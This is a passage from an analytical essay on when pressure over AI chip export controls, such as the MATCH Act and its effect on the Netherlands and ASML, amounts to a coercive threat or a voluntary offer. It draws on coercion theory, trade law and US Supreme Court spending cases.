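No treaty imposes a general duty to sell AI processors, but Article XI of the GATT bars members from restricting exports through bans, quotas or licences, again with exceptions that include the one for security. China relied partly on this article when it filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022. The American legislator's claim that nobody has a right to American technology therefore needs some qualification. Nobody can require Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to accept an order, but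 WTO members have a claim against the American government if it blocks a sale that Nvidia wants to make, unless security justifies doing so.

Security concerns can often justify withholding advanced chips, because the chips have military uses and a buyer may pass them on. The case is weaker when the supplier trusts the buyer with the chips and withholds them only to get the buyer to change its export law on something else.

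Years of open sale might also create a duty. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who deliberately or carelessly leads others to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent the losses they would suffer if it does not happen. These steps can include doing what they expect, warning them in time or compensating them. Selling to a customer for ten years probably isn't enough to create this duty, because the customer knows that sellers change their minds. But a government that advertises itself as a reliable supplier and urges other countries to build their data centres around its chips has also encouraged the reliance that makes a later cut-off so harmful.

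On this reasoning, the duty is usually to give notice, which is why the moral baseline in the chip example was 60. The duty also has limits. A government that relied on one supplier despite frequent rule changes took a risk, and it can't hold the supplier responsible for the whole loss.

### Military protection

Defence treaties create firmer duties than a history of sales, but those duties are often narrower than people think. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The treaty does not set a number of soldiers or aircraft. If an American official responded to an export dispute by threatening to ignore an attack on the Netherlands, that would count as a threat on the moral baseline. Saying he would move a squadron to another country might not, even if Dutch planners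 had expected the squadron to stay.

Members can also leave. A country's NATO membership ends a year after it gives notice, and either side can end America's defence treaties with Japan and South Korea with the same notice. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan this way, giving a year's notice on 1 January 1979. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which America supplies defensive arms but does not promise to fight.

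Informal assurances are weaker because leaders often keep them vague on purpose. They can still bind morally if a state gave something up in return. Ukraine surrendered the nuclear weapons on its territory after receiving security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States in 1994, and many Ukrainians reasonably think this created a moral obligation. A state that has only heard friendly remarks from a visiting defence secretary has a much weaker claim.

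### A proposer that changes the situation first

In the cases so far, the proposer has not changed the recipient's situation before making its proposal. Suppose instead that a state starts at 100 and another government imposes a tariff on its exports, which lowers it to 70. Weeks later, that government promises to lift part of the tariff if the state adopts an export control. Accepting would leave the state at 80, after the cost of the control.

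| Baseline | If the state refuses (70) | If the state accepts (80) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, after the tariff | No change | Gains 10 | Offer |
| 100, before the tariff | Loses 30 | Loses 20 | Threat |

The other government could have announced, while the state was still at 100, that adopting the control would leave the state at 80 and refusing would leave it at 70. That would obviously be a threat. The outcomes are the same in both versions, and only the order of events differs. If the order decided the matter, a thief who stole a bicycle and then offered to sell it back cheaply would be doing the owner a favour, and any government could turn its threats into offers by doing the damage before it opened negotiations.

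The case is different if the tariff had another purpose. A government may have taxed steel imports to protect its own mills, before anyone thought of AI controls, and may now be willing to trade that protection for something else. Would it have imposed the tariff if it had expected to get nothing for removing it? If so, 70 is a more plausible baseline, provided that the tariff was within the binding. This question is open for deals such as Malaysia's 2025 trade agreement with the United States, which followed American tariff increases.

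### Zimmerman on offers that coerce

David Zimmerman gave a general argument for looking behind the current situation. He was writing about capitalists and workers in a 1981 paper, "Coercive Wage Offers", and a reference entry of the same name, *Coercive Wage Offers*, quotes his two conditions. An offer coerces workers if:

1. there is another situation, technologically and economically feasible when the offer is made, that they would strongly prefer to be in before any proposal;
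2. the capitalists prevent them from being in it.

Zimmerman gave the example of a factory owner who has a man kidnapped and taken to an island, leaves him there and returns the next day to offer him a badly paid job. The man accepts because he would otherwise starve. Zimmerman held that this offer coerces him, because the owner is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland. If a second factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, offers the same job at the same wage, he exploits the man's situation without coercing him.

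The government making the offer in the tariff case is like the first factory owner. The state would prefer to be at 100, which was feasible because it was there last month. The government keeps it from returning. A third country that offered the state a loan in exchange for the same export control would be like the second owner.

Zimmerman's conditions also cover situations that have never existed. A country that can buy advanced chips only from American companies might argue that American controls on chipmaking tools have kept Chinese companies from becoming an alternative. If so, an American offer of chips could be coercive even though the country had never had such chips. But it is hard to show that the alternative was feasible. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the advanced chips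 that China makes with older lithography tools are usable, compared with the usual 80%. That is some evidence of what the controls have prevented, but nobody knows how many chips China would have exported without them, or to whom.

Lawrence Alexander objected in 1983 that Zimmerman could not limit the set of feasible alternatives. Capitalists could, for example, give all their capital to the workers. The workers would presumably prefer that, and the capitalists prevent it by declining, so nearly every wage offer would be coercive under Zimmerman's account. Zwolinski similarly complained that Hale had no usable baseline.

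A defender of Zimmerman can reply that declining to give something away is different from preventing someone from having it. The kidnapper interfered with a man who would otherwise have stayed at home. That seems right, but the distinction is harder to apply to states. An American official could describe a low tariff as a favour his government has stopped granting, while the exporting country describes the higher tariff as interference. The binding helps decide between these descriptions, but then we are using a moral baseline again. Zimmerman wanted to avoid this because he thought it an advantage of his account that one could identify coercion without first settling what justice requires.

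Another difficulty arises when no single party closes off the alternative. The pattern of ownership may leave all workers with poor options, even where many employers compete for them. The philosopher Ann Cudd has argued that such a structure can be coercive whatever the individual employers intend. Similarly, every government with advanced chips or tools might attach the same conditions, and each could truthfully deny being the one that closes off the alternative. It seems fair to treat these governments as one proposer if they coordinated their rules, but Zimmerman's conditions do not clearly apply if they reached the same policy separately.

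### Gruber on removing the status quo

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber described how powerful states can remove the status quo as an option for other states without threatening anyone. In *Ruling the World* (2000), he explained why governments join international arrangements that leave them worse off than before, though many scholars had assumed that a state which joins freely must expect to gain. Some states have what Gruber called "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can benefit by cooperating among themselves whether or not others follow. When they do cooperate, conditions change for everyone else, so an outsider can only join or stay out under the new conditions.

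One of Gruber's main examples was the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and the United States signed a free-trade agreement in 1988, which gave Canadian exporters an advantage over Mexican ones in the American market. Mexico's government sought an agreement of its own in 1990. On Gruber's reading, it would have preferred that no such agreements existed, but once its neighbours had one, staying out was worse than joining. In the numbers used above, Mexico would have valued a world without the agreements at 100, joining at 80 and staying out at 70.

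That ranking is hard to verify. Mexico's then president, Carlos Salinas, was already opening up the economy and may have wanted a treaty to make his reforms difficult to reverse. If so, membership was better for him than the situation before the treaty. Outsiders can see that a government joined, but not what it would have chosen if nothing had changed.

Gruber's argument is more useful as a warning about evidence than as a test of coercion. A long list of members does not show that they all prefer the new arrangement to the old situation, yet the founders may have done nothing wrong. Canada and the United States were entitled to lower tariffs on each other's goods, and they didn't owe Mexico a promise never to cooperate. Mexico therefore received an offer, judged against the moral baseline. A tariff above the maximum a government has committed to can produce the same ranking of 100, 80 and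 70 and still be a threat, because the government had no right to impose it.

### How long before a burden becomes the baseline

The United States has charged a 25% tariff on imported light trucks since the 1960s, when it imposed the tariff in retaliation during a dispute with European countries over chicken. Manufacturers have since chosen factory sites with the tariff in mind. If the United States offered to lift it in return for an AI control, hardly anyone would say that the fair baseline was 1962, before the tariff existed. A pre-tariff baseline would be more plausible if the tariff had been imposed last week. At some point between a week and several decades, an imposed burden becomes part of the normal course of events.

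A small calculation shows how this happens for the expected baseline. Let *p* be the probability that the tariff in our example would have ended without any deal. Then:

expected baseline = 70 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* = 70 + 30*p*

Just after the tariff begins, people may think it will probably collapse under protests or lawsuits. If *p* is 0.5, the baseline is 85, and the promise of 80 leaves the state worse off than it would expect to be without a deal. After several years, *p* may have fallen to 0.1. The baseline is then 73, and the promise leaves the state 7 better off. The promise is better than the baseline whenever *p* is below one third. But if the government also says that it will keep the tariff until the state agrees, refusing leaves the state at 70, which is below the baseline whenever *p* is greater than zero.

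The proposer has a large influence on *p*. It can lower the expected baseline just by convincingly declaring its tariff permanent. This is a good reason not to rely on expectations alone when the proposer caused the burden.

Rights last longer, though not always indefinitely. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can lose the right to invoke another state's breach if it waives the claim or if its conduct shows that it has accepted the claim's lapse. There is no fixed time limit, and a state can preserve its claim by continuing to protest. In 1992 the philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argued that some moral claims to land taken from indigenous peoples fade as circumstances change and people build their lives around the new arrangement. This is plausible for old injustices, but it also rewards wrongdoers who hold out long enough, so the argument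 should carry little weight while the government that imposed a burden is still using that burden to bargain.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) raises all of these issues. It would give the Commerce and State Departments 150 days to persuade each ally that makes key equipment to match American controls. The ally would have to require licences, and normally refuse them, for exports of that equipment to China and other "countries of concern". It would also have to restrict sales to and servicing at certain chip factories. The departments can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking verifiable steps to comply. If they certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security, Commerce must apply the controls to the ally's exports itself.

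The House texts are stricter in one respect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) also sets a 150-day deadline, but it then applies American controls to any ally that has not matched them, without requiring a finding that diplomacy has failed. A later committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days.

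The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened one provision so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, instead of being banned outright from doing so. The final deadline was still unclear. Hindustan Times wrote that allies would have eight months, which matches the House committee's version, but *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, gave 150 days for the Senate's amendment to the defence bill.

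The 100/70/80 example fits the Dutch case fairly well, although the numbers are only illustrative. The Netherlands is at 100 today, and would fall to 70 if the United States imposed its controls or to 80 if the Dutch adopted equivalent ones. ASML would lose Chinese sales in both cases. By agreeing, the Dutch government would at least keep the licensing decisions in The Hague. It might also spare ASML some trouble in China, where the authorities can list foreign organisations that help to carry out foreign extraterritorial laws, according to the Dutch trade minister's answers to parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026).

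Until the deadline passes, the Netherlands would be at 100 and would fall to 70 by refusing, so by the expected baseline it faces a threat. After the deadline it would already be at 70, and the Senate text's provision allowing Commerce to lift American controls once an ally has matched them would look like an offer worth 10. But an ally that gives in on day 200 has received no better a proposal than one that gave in on day 100.

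The MATCH Act resembles Gruber's cases because the ally loses the status quo whatever it decides. But Canada and the United States could benefit from their trade agreement without Mexico, whereas the bill's stated aim is to align allied controls. The bill is much closer to a threat than to go-it-alone power, because American officials would impose its controls in response to an ally's refusal and could lift them once the ally complied.

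Supporters can question whether 100 was the right starting point. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has tended to tighten its own controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, still can, and servicing brings in up to 25% of an allied company's income. On this view, the allies have had a grace period and should have expected it to end. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it does not show that the allies promised to follow, and one government's assumption about another's future policy is a weak basis for a baseline.

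The argument from American technology also varies in strength. It is fairly strong when an American company supplies a major component. But the bill also covers foreign products with more than zero per cent controlled American content, and even products containing chips presumed to have been made with American technology or equipment. ASML designed its machines when it could buy American parts on easier terms. Imposing new conditions because it depends on those parts treats it like the established customer in the chip example, so the case for giving it at least some notice is also strong. Supporters could answer that 150 or 240 days counts as notice.

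The Dutch government's main objection is that every country is responsible for its own export-control law, as the minister said in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), an exchange of written questions and answers from May. He shared the concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. But he said that under the EU regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses, Dutch officials judge each application on its merits and do not single out countries, so a policy of general refusal would be a real change. In November he said the bill goes "too far" because it covers technologies that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026).

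If the Dutch are right about jurisdiction, the moral baseline includes freedom from American rules on Dutch exports, and the bill is a threat however little money is at stake. Zhang, reporting for *The Epoch Times*, wrote that ASML already expected China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026. Losses from the bill should be measured against the lower figure, because using the 2025 share would exaggerate them.

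An earlier episode shows how the Dutch position can change once American controls are in place. In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require licences for two ASML lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had already blocked from sale to Chinese customers. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* described the result as "same rules, a different regulator". This could be an example of Gruber's mechanism, with the Dutch taking back control of a restriction they could no longer prevent. But the Dutch may well have wanted the rule by then. The responsible minister said that she acted for Dutch security, and the prime minister, Dick Schoof, had been sceptical of China since he ran the Dutch intelligence service.

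European governments have resisted such controls successfully before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended American restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. This time Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers, Xinhua reported. Sjoerdsma has told parliament that if Congress adopts the MATCH Act, his government will still try to stop it from taking effect. If the Dutch keep opposing the controls, it would be hard to claim later that they had accepted American control of their exports as normal.

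## Whether refusing was a reasonable option

The baseline determines whether a proposal is a threat, but whether the state could reasonably refuse it depends on how badly off the state would be, in absolute terms, if it refused.

In the chip example, measured against the expected baseline, the established customer faces a threat and the newcomer receives an offer, but both end up at 40 if they refuse. If a country needs at least 50 to keep its hospitals and power grid working, neither can reasonably refuse. If 30 is enough, both can, though the customer loses far more by refusing. In practice the two countries might need different minimums, because the customer has probably built its hospital systems around the chips, while the newcomer's hospitals have always managed without them.

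### Olsaretti on acceptable alternatives

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argued in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that being free to do something else is not enough to make a choice voluntary. Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008) retells two of her examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, but she stays because she would die on the journey, so her choice to stay is not voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that she can't cross, but she is happy there, so she stays voluntarily even though she isn't free to leave.

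Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes every alternative is unacceptable. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that Olsaretti judges unacceptability by an objective standard. Olsaretti doesn't fully define this standard, but going without food, water or shelter would count as unacceptable. Colburn imagines a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. The guest still drinks it voluntarily, since another drink would have done him no harm. Similarly, a state's refusal of AI controls isn't unacceptable just because its trade minister calls it unthinkable.

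Whether a person acts voluntarily also depends on what she believes about her situation, even if she is wrong. In another of Colburn's examples, a robber points a gun at a bank manager called Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks he will kill her if she refuses. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acted non-voluntarily. The same is true of a government that agrees to AI controls because it believes a bluff about its chip supplies.

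Finally, a lack of alternatives makes a choice involuntary only if it is the reason for the choice. Bornschein describes a worker who knows he would starve without his job but would have taken it even if he had other ways to live. He works there voluntarily. A government that always wanted an export control can likewise adopt it voluntarily even while a supplier threatens to ruin the country.

Colburn proposed narrowing the definition. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond jumps in because doing anything else would be morally unacceptable, yet it would be odd to say she saved the baby non-voluntarily. Colburn therefore counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or people whose welfare she treats as her own. Under this definition, a government acts voluntarily when it bans a dangerous AI model because it thinks allowing the model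 would be unconscionable.

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn's article of the same title, Olsaretti accepted his point about beliefs but not this restriction. She thought the moral character of the options should be able to affect whether a choice is voluntary. Her view is understandable. If a supplier threatened to cut off medicine to a third country unless a government changed its export law, the government might give in for the sake of people it has no responsibility for. Colburn's restriction seems to make that choice voluntary, which is hard to believe.

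### The view that only wrongful limits count

Nozick held a rival view, which he set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Other people's actions always limit what we can do, but in his view they make our choices non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. Hirose, in *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, a review of Olsaretti's book, gives her reconstruction of the reasoning. An employer offers badly paid, hazardous work to a worker who would otherwise starve. Then:

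1. if the employer acts within his rights, he does not infringe the worker's rights;
2. if he does not infringe the worker's rights, he does not make the worker unfree;
3. if the worker is not unfree, the worker acts voluntarily.

It follows that the worker takes the job voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects the third step, for the same reason that Daisy can be free to leave the city and still stay non-voluntarily. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) opens with a joke about this from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. A profiteering mess officer charges soldiers their entire pay for meals, but leaves them the alternative of starving because he detests coercion.

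Olsaretti's account allows that people can be forced without anyone forcing them, and so does ordinary speech. Most people would say that a storm forced a ship's crew to throw its cargo overboard, an example that goes back to Aristotle. De Jasay complained about this feature of Olsaretti's account in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*.

A stronger objection is that consent can be valid even when a person has no acceptable alternative. Wertheimer gives the example of a gangrene patient who consents to surgery, and *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* makes the same point about life-saving operations in general. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* also defends the view that people in unwelcome circumstances, such as patients with no other treatment, can still choose voluntarily. However, *Providing free heroin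 to addicts participating in research* criticises the usual definition in medical ethics, which covers control by another person or a loss of self-control, because it leaves out the pressure that social circumstances can exert.

Olsaretti can accept that the patient's consent is valid. Her definition concerns whether a choice was voluntary, and some non-voluntary choices may still give permission, though it is hard to say which. The philosopher Gordon Barnes described a traveller lost in the desert who meets someone who knows the way. The guide lets the traveller follow him out, and there is nothing unjust about that. Olsaretti replied that it would be unjust for the guide to demand ten years' work at subsistence wages in return, because he would be contributing to a forced choice by setting those terms. Bornschein answers that the traveller has no choice because he is lost, which isn't the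 guide's doing. That is true, but the guide chose the terms and could have asked for less.

### A poor state and a generous offer

Suppose a rich country offers a poor one subsidised chips, a new power station and training for its engineers. In return, the poor country must adopt export controls and exclude Chinese suppliers from its data centres. If it declines, everything goes on as before.

On Nozick's view, the poor country accepts voluntarily, provided that nobody wrongfully made it poor or closed off its other options. On Olsaretti's account, the answer depends on what continuing "as before" would be like. If people have food and electricity and the economy is growing slowly, refusing is acceptable. Colburn notes that one excellent option doesn't make another unacceptable, so this holds even if the offer is so good that refusing it would be foolish. If instead the hospitals lose power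 every night and the government accepts for that reason, its agreement is non-voluntary, even though the rich country has only offered to help.

This result may seem unfair to the rich country, and it could harm the poor one. Bornschein argues that if non-voluntary contracts were unenforceable, the very poor could make no binding contracts at all, even with each other. Lenders would charge them more or stay away. A government whose promises were not binding would have the same trouble. In a passage that Gauthier quotes, Wertheimer similarly argues that people need to make agreements because resources are scarce, so rules about consent have to work in bad circumstances too.

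These are good reasons to let some non-voluntary agreements bind, but they don't show that the poor country had a choice. Nozick's view is better suited to deciding whether the rich country did anything wrong. Outsiders who ask whether a state agreed voluntarily want to know whether its government could have refused, and Nozick's view can't distinguish governments that could have from those that couldn't.

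The length of the commitment also matters. Bornschein observes that an employee who can quit at any time hasn't committed himself to staying, so it matters less whether he took the job voluntarily. A poor country that can drop the controls next year, and lose next year's chips, has given up much less than one that must exclude Chinese suppliers for twenty years.

### Measuring the cost of refusal

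Olsaretti wrote about individuals, whose basic needs are fairly easy to list. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* draws on theories of human need in working out what a person must have to be able to turn down a deal, and it recommends a basic income. The nearest equivalents for a state are probably stockpiles, financial reserves and a second supplier. A state without them can lose a great deal by refusing.

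The simplest measure is the yearly loss as a share of national output. For a country that produces 500 billion dollars a year, losing 10 billion a year by refusing would be a loss of 2%. Past recessions give some idea of how serious losses of different sizes are. The euro area's output fell by more than 4% in 2009, which was painful, but its governments went on providing basic services. Greece lost about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013, and many Greeks went without medical care. These cases suggest that a country can live with a loss of 2% and that a loss of 25% is very likely unacceptable. People will reasonably disagree about much of the range in between.

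A loss that is a small share of national output can be a large share of the government's budget. If the 10 billion, or 2% of output, is foreign aid paid directly to the treasury, and the government spends only 15% of output, refusing costs it 2 / 15, or about 13%, of its budget. It would have to cut services or find the money elsewhere. If the 10 billion is lost sales by private companies, the treasury loses only the tax on those sales.

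Time matters as much as the yearly amount:

total loss = yearly loss × years needed to find another supplier

If the country can replace the supplier in six months, it loses 5 billion, or 1% of one year's output. If replacement takes five years, it loses 50 billion, or 10%. These figures hold only if the loss starts immediately, which isn't always the case. A state that can't buy new AI chips still has its old ones and falls behind gradually, while one that rents computing power from foreign data centres could lose access immediately.

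The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Ten billion dollars spread over a population of 20 million is 500 dollars each. If the same loss falls on one town that depends on one factory, some families may lose their homes. However, a government able to compensate them can't cite their hardship as proof that it had to agree.

The Dutch loss looks manageable by these measures. ASML sold machines and services worth about 33 billion euros in 2025, and it expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. At 2025 sales levels, that share would be about 6.6 billion euros, or slightly more than half a per cent of Dutch output of roughly 1.2 trillion. This probably overstates the direct loss, because the machines contain many imported parts and the MATCH Act wouldn't stop every Chinese sale, but it leaves out any retaliation by China or further penalties from the United States. Even so,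 the Netherlands seems able to refuse, whether or not the bill is a threat. The region around Eindhoven, where ASML and many of its suppliers are based, would suffer most.

### The government and the people

So far "the state" has meant both a government and the people it governs, but their interests can differ. A president might accept AI controls because he would lose the next election if he refused, even though the public would hardly notice the economic loss. Another might refuse and let the public go hungry while his own family stays comfortable.

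It makes sense to judge the alternatives by what would happen to the people, since they are the ones with basic needs. Losing office is unpleasant, but it isn't like losing food or shelter. The reason for agreeing, however, has to be the government's, because a population doesn't usually have a single reason. So an agreement is non-voluntary if the government made it because it believed refusing would do unacceptable harm to its people. This is close to Colburn's version, in which a person can be forced by harm to others whose welfare she treats as her own.

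Under this definition, a dictator agrees voluntarily if he accepts an export control that puts thousands of people out of work in exchange for chips for his security services. Those people have a serious complaint that nobody asked them, and their government's voluntary agreement does not address it.

### The line the United States Supreme Court drew

American judges have had to decide when one government's financial pressure leaves another with no real choice. In 1984 Congress told the Transportation Secretary to withhold some highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). South Dakota would have lost only 5% of its money from certain highway programmes, which the majority called a "relatively small financial inducement". According to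 the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole*, the majority did not suggest what percentage would have been too much.

All fifty states had raised their drinking age to 21 by 1988. Universal agreement is therefore poor evidence that nobody could have refused.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented for a different reason. In the extract printed in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, she accepts that Congress can require the highways it pays for to be safe, but finds the drinking age too loosely connected to road building. By the same reasoning, a chip supplier would have a stronger case for asking a buyer to guard the chips than for asking it to change its laws on unrelated exports.

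The Court reached the opposite conclusion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), or *NFIB*. Congress had expanded Medicaid, a health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund jointly. States that refused to cover more people risked losing all their federal Medicaid money, including what they already received for existing patients. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, a supplement to a law textbook, that the Court ruled this threat unconstitutional by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threatened loss of over 10% of a state's overall budget "economic dragooning", as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012).

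Roberts compared the sums with those in the earlier case:

| | *Dole* (1987) | *NFIB* (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of the state's budget | Less than 0.5% | More than 10% |
| Ruling | Allowed | Unconstitutional |

The 5% in *Dole* was a share of one kind of grant. It is easy to misread as a share of the state's budget, the measure that mattered in 2012. Roberts declined to say where the line falls between 0.5% and 10% of a state's budget.

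Besides citing the size of the loss, he treated the expansion as a new programme, so in his view Congress was threatening money that the states already received for something else. Gillman and his co-authors mention Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's suggestion that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and replaced it with a single larger programme. States would then have faced the same choice, but one could describe the money as a new offer instead of a threat to existing funds. The judges were arguing about both the baseline and the states' ability to refuse, and Wertheimer's test also combines the two.

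The analogy with foreign countries is imperfect. The United States Constitution gives Congress limited powers, partly to protect citizens from a central government that controls everything. No constitution places similar limits on what the United States may ask of the Netherlands. Federal grants also come largely from taxes that residents of the states pay, which gives a state a stronger claim to the money than a foreign buyer has to American chips. But states elect members of Congress, who can vote against a condition they dislike. The Dutch have no vote there, but they can retaliate, look for other suppliers or impose their own trade restrictions, and South Dakota has no comparable options.

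The 10% figure also shouldn't be carried over to trade, because a grant goes straight into a state's budget, while a chip ban or a tariff affects companies first. The lesson from the two cases is to measure the loss against everything the government has to pay for, and to be wary of figures that give it as a share of something smaller.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Whether a state can reasonably refuse may depend on what other states do. Suppose a supplier asks several countries to adopt an AI control. A country that accepts loses 15 from the control itself. If they all refuse, the supplier can't punish them all heavily, and each loses 5. If at least one accepts, the supplier can concentrate its punishment on those that refuse, and each of them loses 40.

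| | All the others refuse | At least one other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| This country refuses | Loses 5 | Loses 40 |
| This country accepts | Loses 15 | Loses 15 |

Every country would rather lose 5 than 15, so all of them prefer refusing together to accepting together. If a country is sure that the others will refuse, it should refuse too. But if it thinks that even one will give in, it should accept. Let *p* be the probability that all the others refuse. Then refusing is the better choice only if:

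5*p* + 40(1 − *p*) < 15, so *p* > 25/35, or about 71%

With one other country involved, refusing takes a fair amount of trust. With nine others deciding independently, each must be about 96% likely to refuse for there to be a 71% chance that all nine will. A country can therefore be right to give in even if it expects each of its partners to refuse.

A supplier that approaches the countries separately can exploit this. It could offer the first country a bonus worth 11, which cuts that country's loss from accepting from 15 to 4. The country now prefers to accept even if it is certain that all the others will refuse. Once it signs, the others lose 40 by refusing, so they accept without a bonus. Together the ten countries lose 4 + 9 × 15 = 139, when they could have lost 50, and the supplier pays only 11. In 1991 the economists Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described how a monopolist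 could similarly keep out a rival by signing exclusive contracts with just enough customers.

If losing 40 is unacceptable, each of the last nine countries signs because it has no acceptable alternative. Refusing together would have meant losing only 5, but no country could choose that by itself. If they belonged to a group that met every month and never raised the matter, though, they passed up a chance to make refusal acceptable. The European Union is such a group, and since 2023 a regulation has let it respond jointly when a foreign government puts economic pressure on one member. It also sets tariffs as a bloc, but its members still decide on most individual export licences, so a foreign government can press them one at a time.

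A country that doesn't want to give in or refuse alone can also wait. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes delay and hedging as a strategy of states with some technological capacity, using South Korea, Singapore and India as cases. Waiting lets a government see what others decide, but Tran finds that staying unaligned between the United States and China has become harder. Waiting also won't help against a supplier that sets a deadline or gives its best terms to whoever signs first.

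### Chinese chips and open models as an alternative

For many countries, China is the obvious second supplier, but it is a much better alternative for AI models than for the chips that run them.

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and no foreign government can withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. These models are usually behind the best closed ones. In January 2026, Tran estimated the gap between open and proprietary language models at five to twelve months. A hospital or tax office can often tolerate that delay, but a cyber defence agency might not.

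Price also makes refusing easier. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cited estimates that Chinese digital products cost up to 30 to 40% less than foreign competitors'. It also warned that "good enough" Chinese systems could become the default in much of the world. An American threat to withhold models is therefore fairly weak against a country that mainly wants to use AI in public services.

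For advanced AI chips, by contrast, the same analysis described the United States as the only country able to export large quantities, because China could not make enough even for its own needs. Chinese production may have grown since then, but the low yields Hindustan Times reported suggest it was still difficult in 2026. Washington can also make Chinese chips riskier to use. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could break American export rules.

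Switching takes time even when the chips are available. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a country leaving an established computing system needs new infrastructure, new software and retrained staff. A government that hasn't built much yet can choose between suppliers more easily than one with ten years of American equipment, as many of America's closest allies have.

A Chinese supplier may attach its own conditions, in which case a state that turns to it replaces one form of dependence with another. Those conditions don't make the alternative unacceptable, and a state can still refuse a supplier more easily when two want its business than when only one does.

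### Signs that an agreement was voluntary

Measuring what a state would have lost by refusing can show whether it had an acceptable alternative. On Olsaretti's account, we also need to know why it agreed, and governments have reasons to conceal this. A minister who gave in to pressure may want to look decisive, while one who wanted the rule may blame foreigners for the losses it causes.

The best place to start is often what the government wanted before the pressure began. Draft laws, party manifestos and parliamentary debates may show that it was already moving towards the same rule. This evidence is strongest when it dates from before anyone expected a foreign request, because a government that sees one coming may act early to appear independent. Evidence of earlier opposition to a safety rule can also mislead, because the government may have changed its mind after learning something new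 about the risk.

Changes to the terms are another sign that a state could reasonably have refused. If a supplier asks for a permanent control but accepts a five-year one with a right to withdraw, the other government probably had some power to say no. Softer wording in the preamble shows very little, since a proposer can concede it without losing anything. A state that won no changes may have had no power to refuse, or it may have been satisfied with the first draft.

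The most revealing evidence often comes after the pressure ends. The ruling in *NFIB* is an unusually clear example because it left the federal offer in place but stopped Congress from taking away a state's existing Medicaid money. The federal government offered to pay the full cost of newly eligible patients for the first three years, yet only about half of the states took part when the expansion began in January 2014. Under the original penalty, most of the others would probably have joined, and an observer could not have told the willing states from the unwilling. Many states that declined at first joined later, so an early refusal did not always reflect lasting opposition.

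Repealing a control usually tells outsiders more than keeping it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government that wanted the control has a 90% chance of keeping it after the pressure ends, and one that only gave in has a 50% chance. If outsiders initially thought the two cases equally likely, they should become 64% confident that the government wanted the control if it keeps it, and only 17% confident if it repeals it. The 50% is plausible because companies will have adjusted to the control by then, and officials may not want to spend another year changing the law.

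A quick repeal suggests that a state did not want the rule for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether a penalty or a reward had persuaded the state to adopt it. A state that adopted a control in return for yearly chip deliveries and dropped it when the deliveries stopped may only have treated the deal as finished. Malaysia's repudiation of its 2025 trade agreement with the United States raises the same difficulty, because the agreement combined relief from tariffs with other commitments. In most cases the pressure never fully ends. South Dakota, for example, still has a drinking age of 21 and would still lose highway money if it lowered the age.

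## Access to AI chips as the condition

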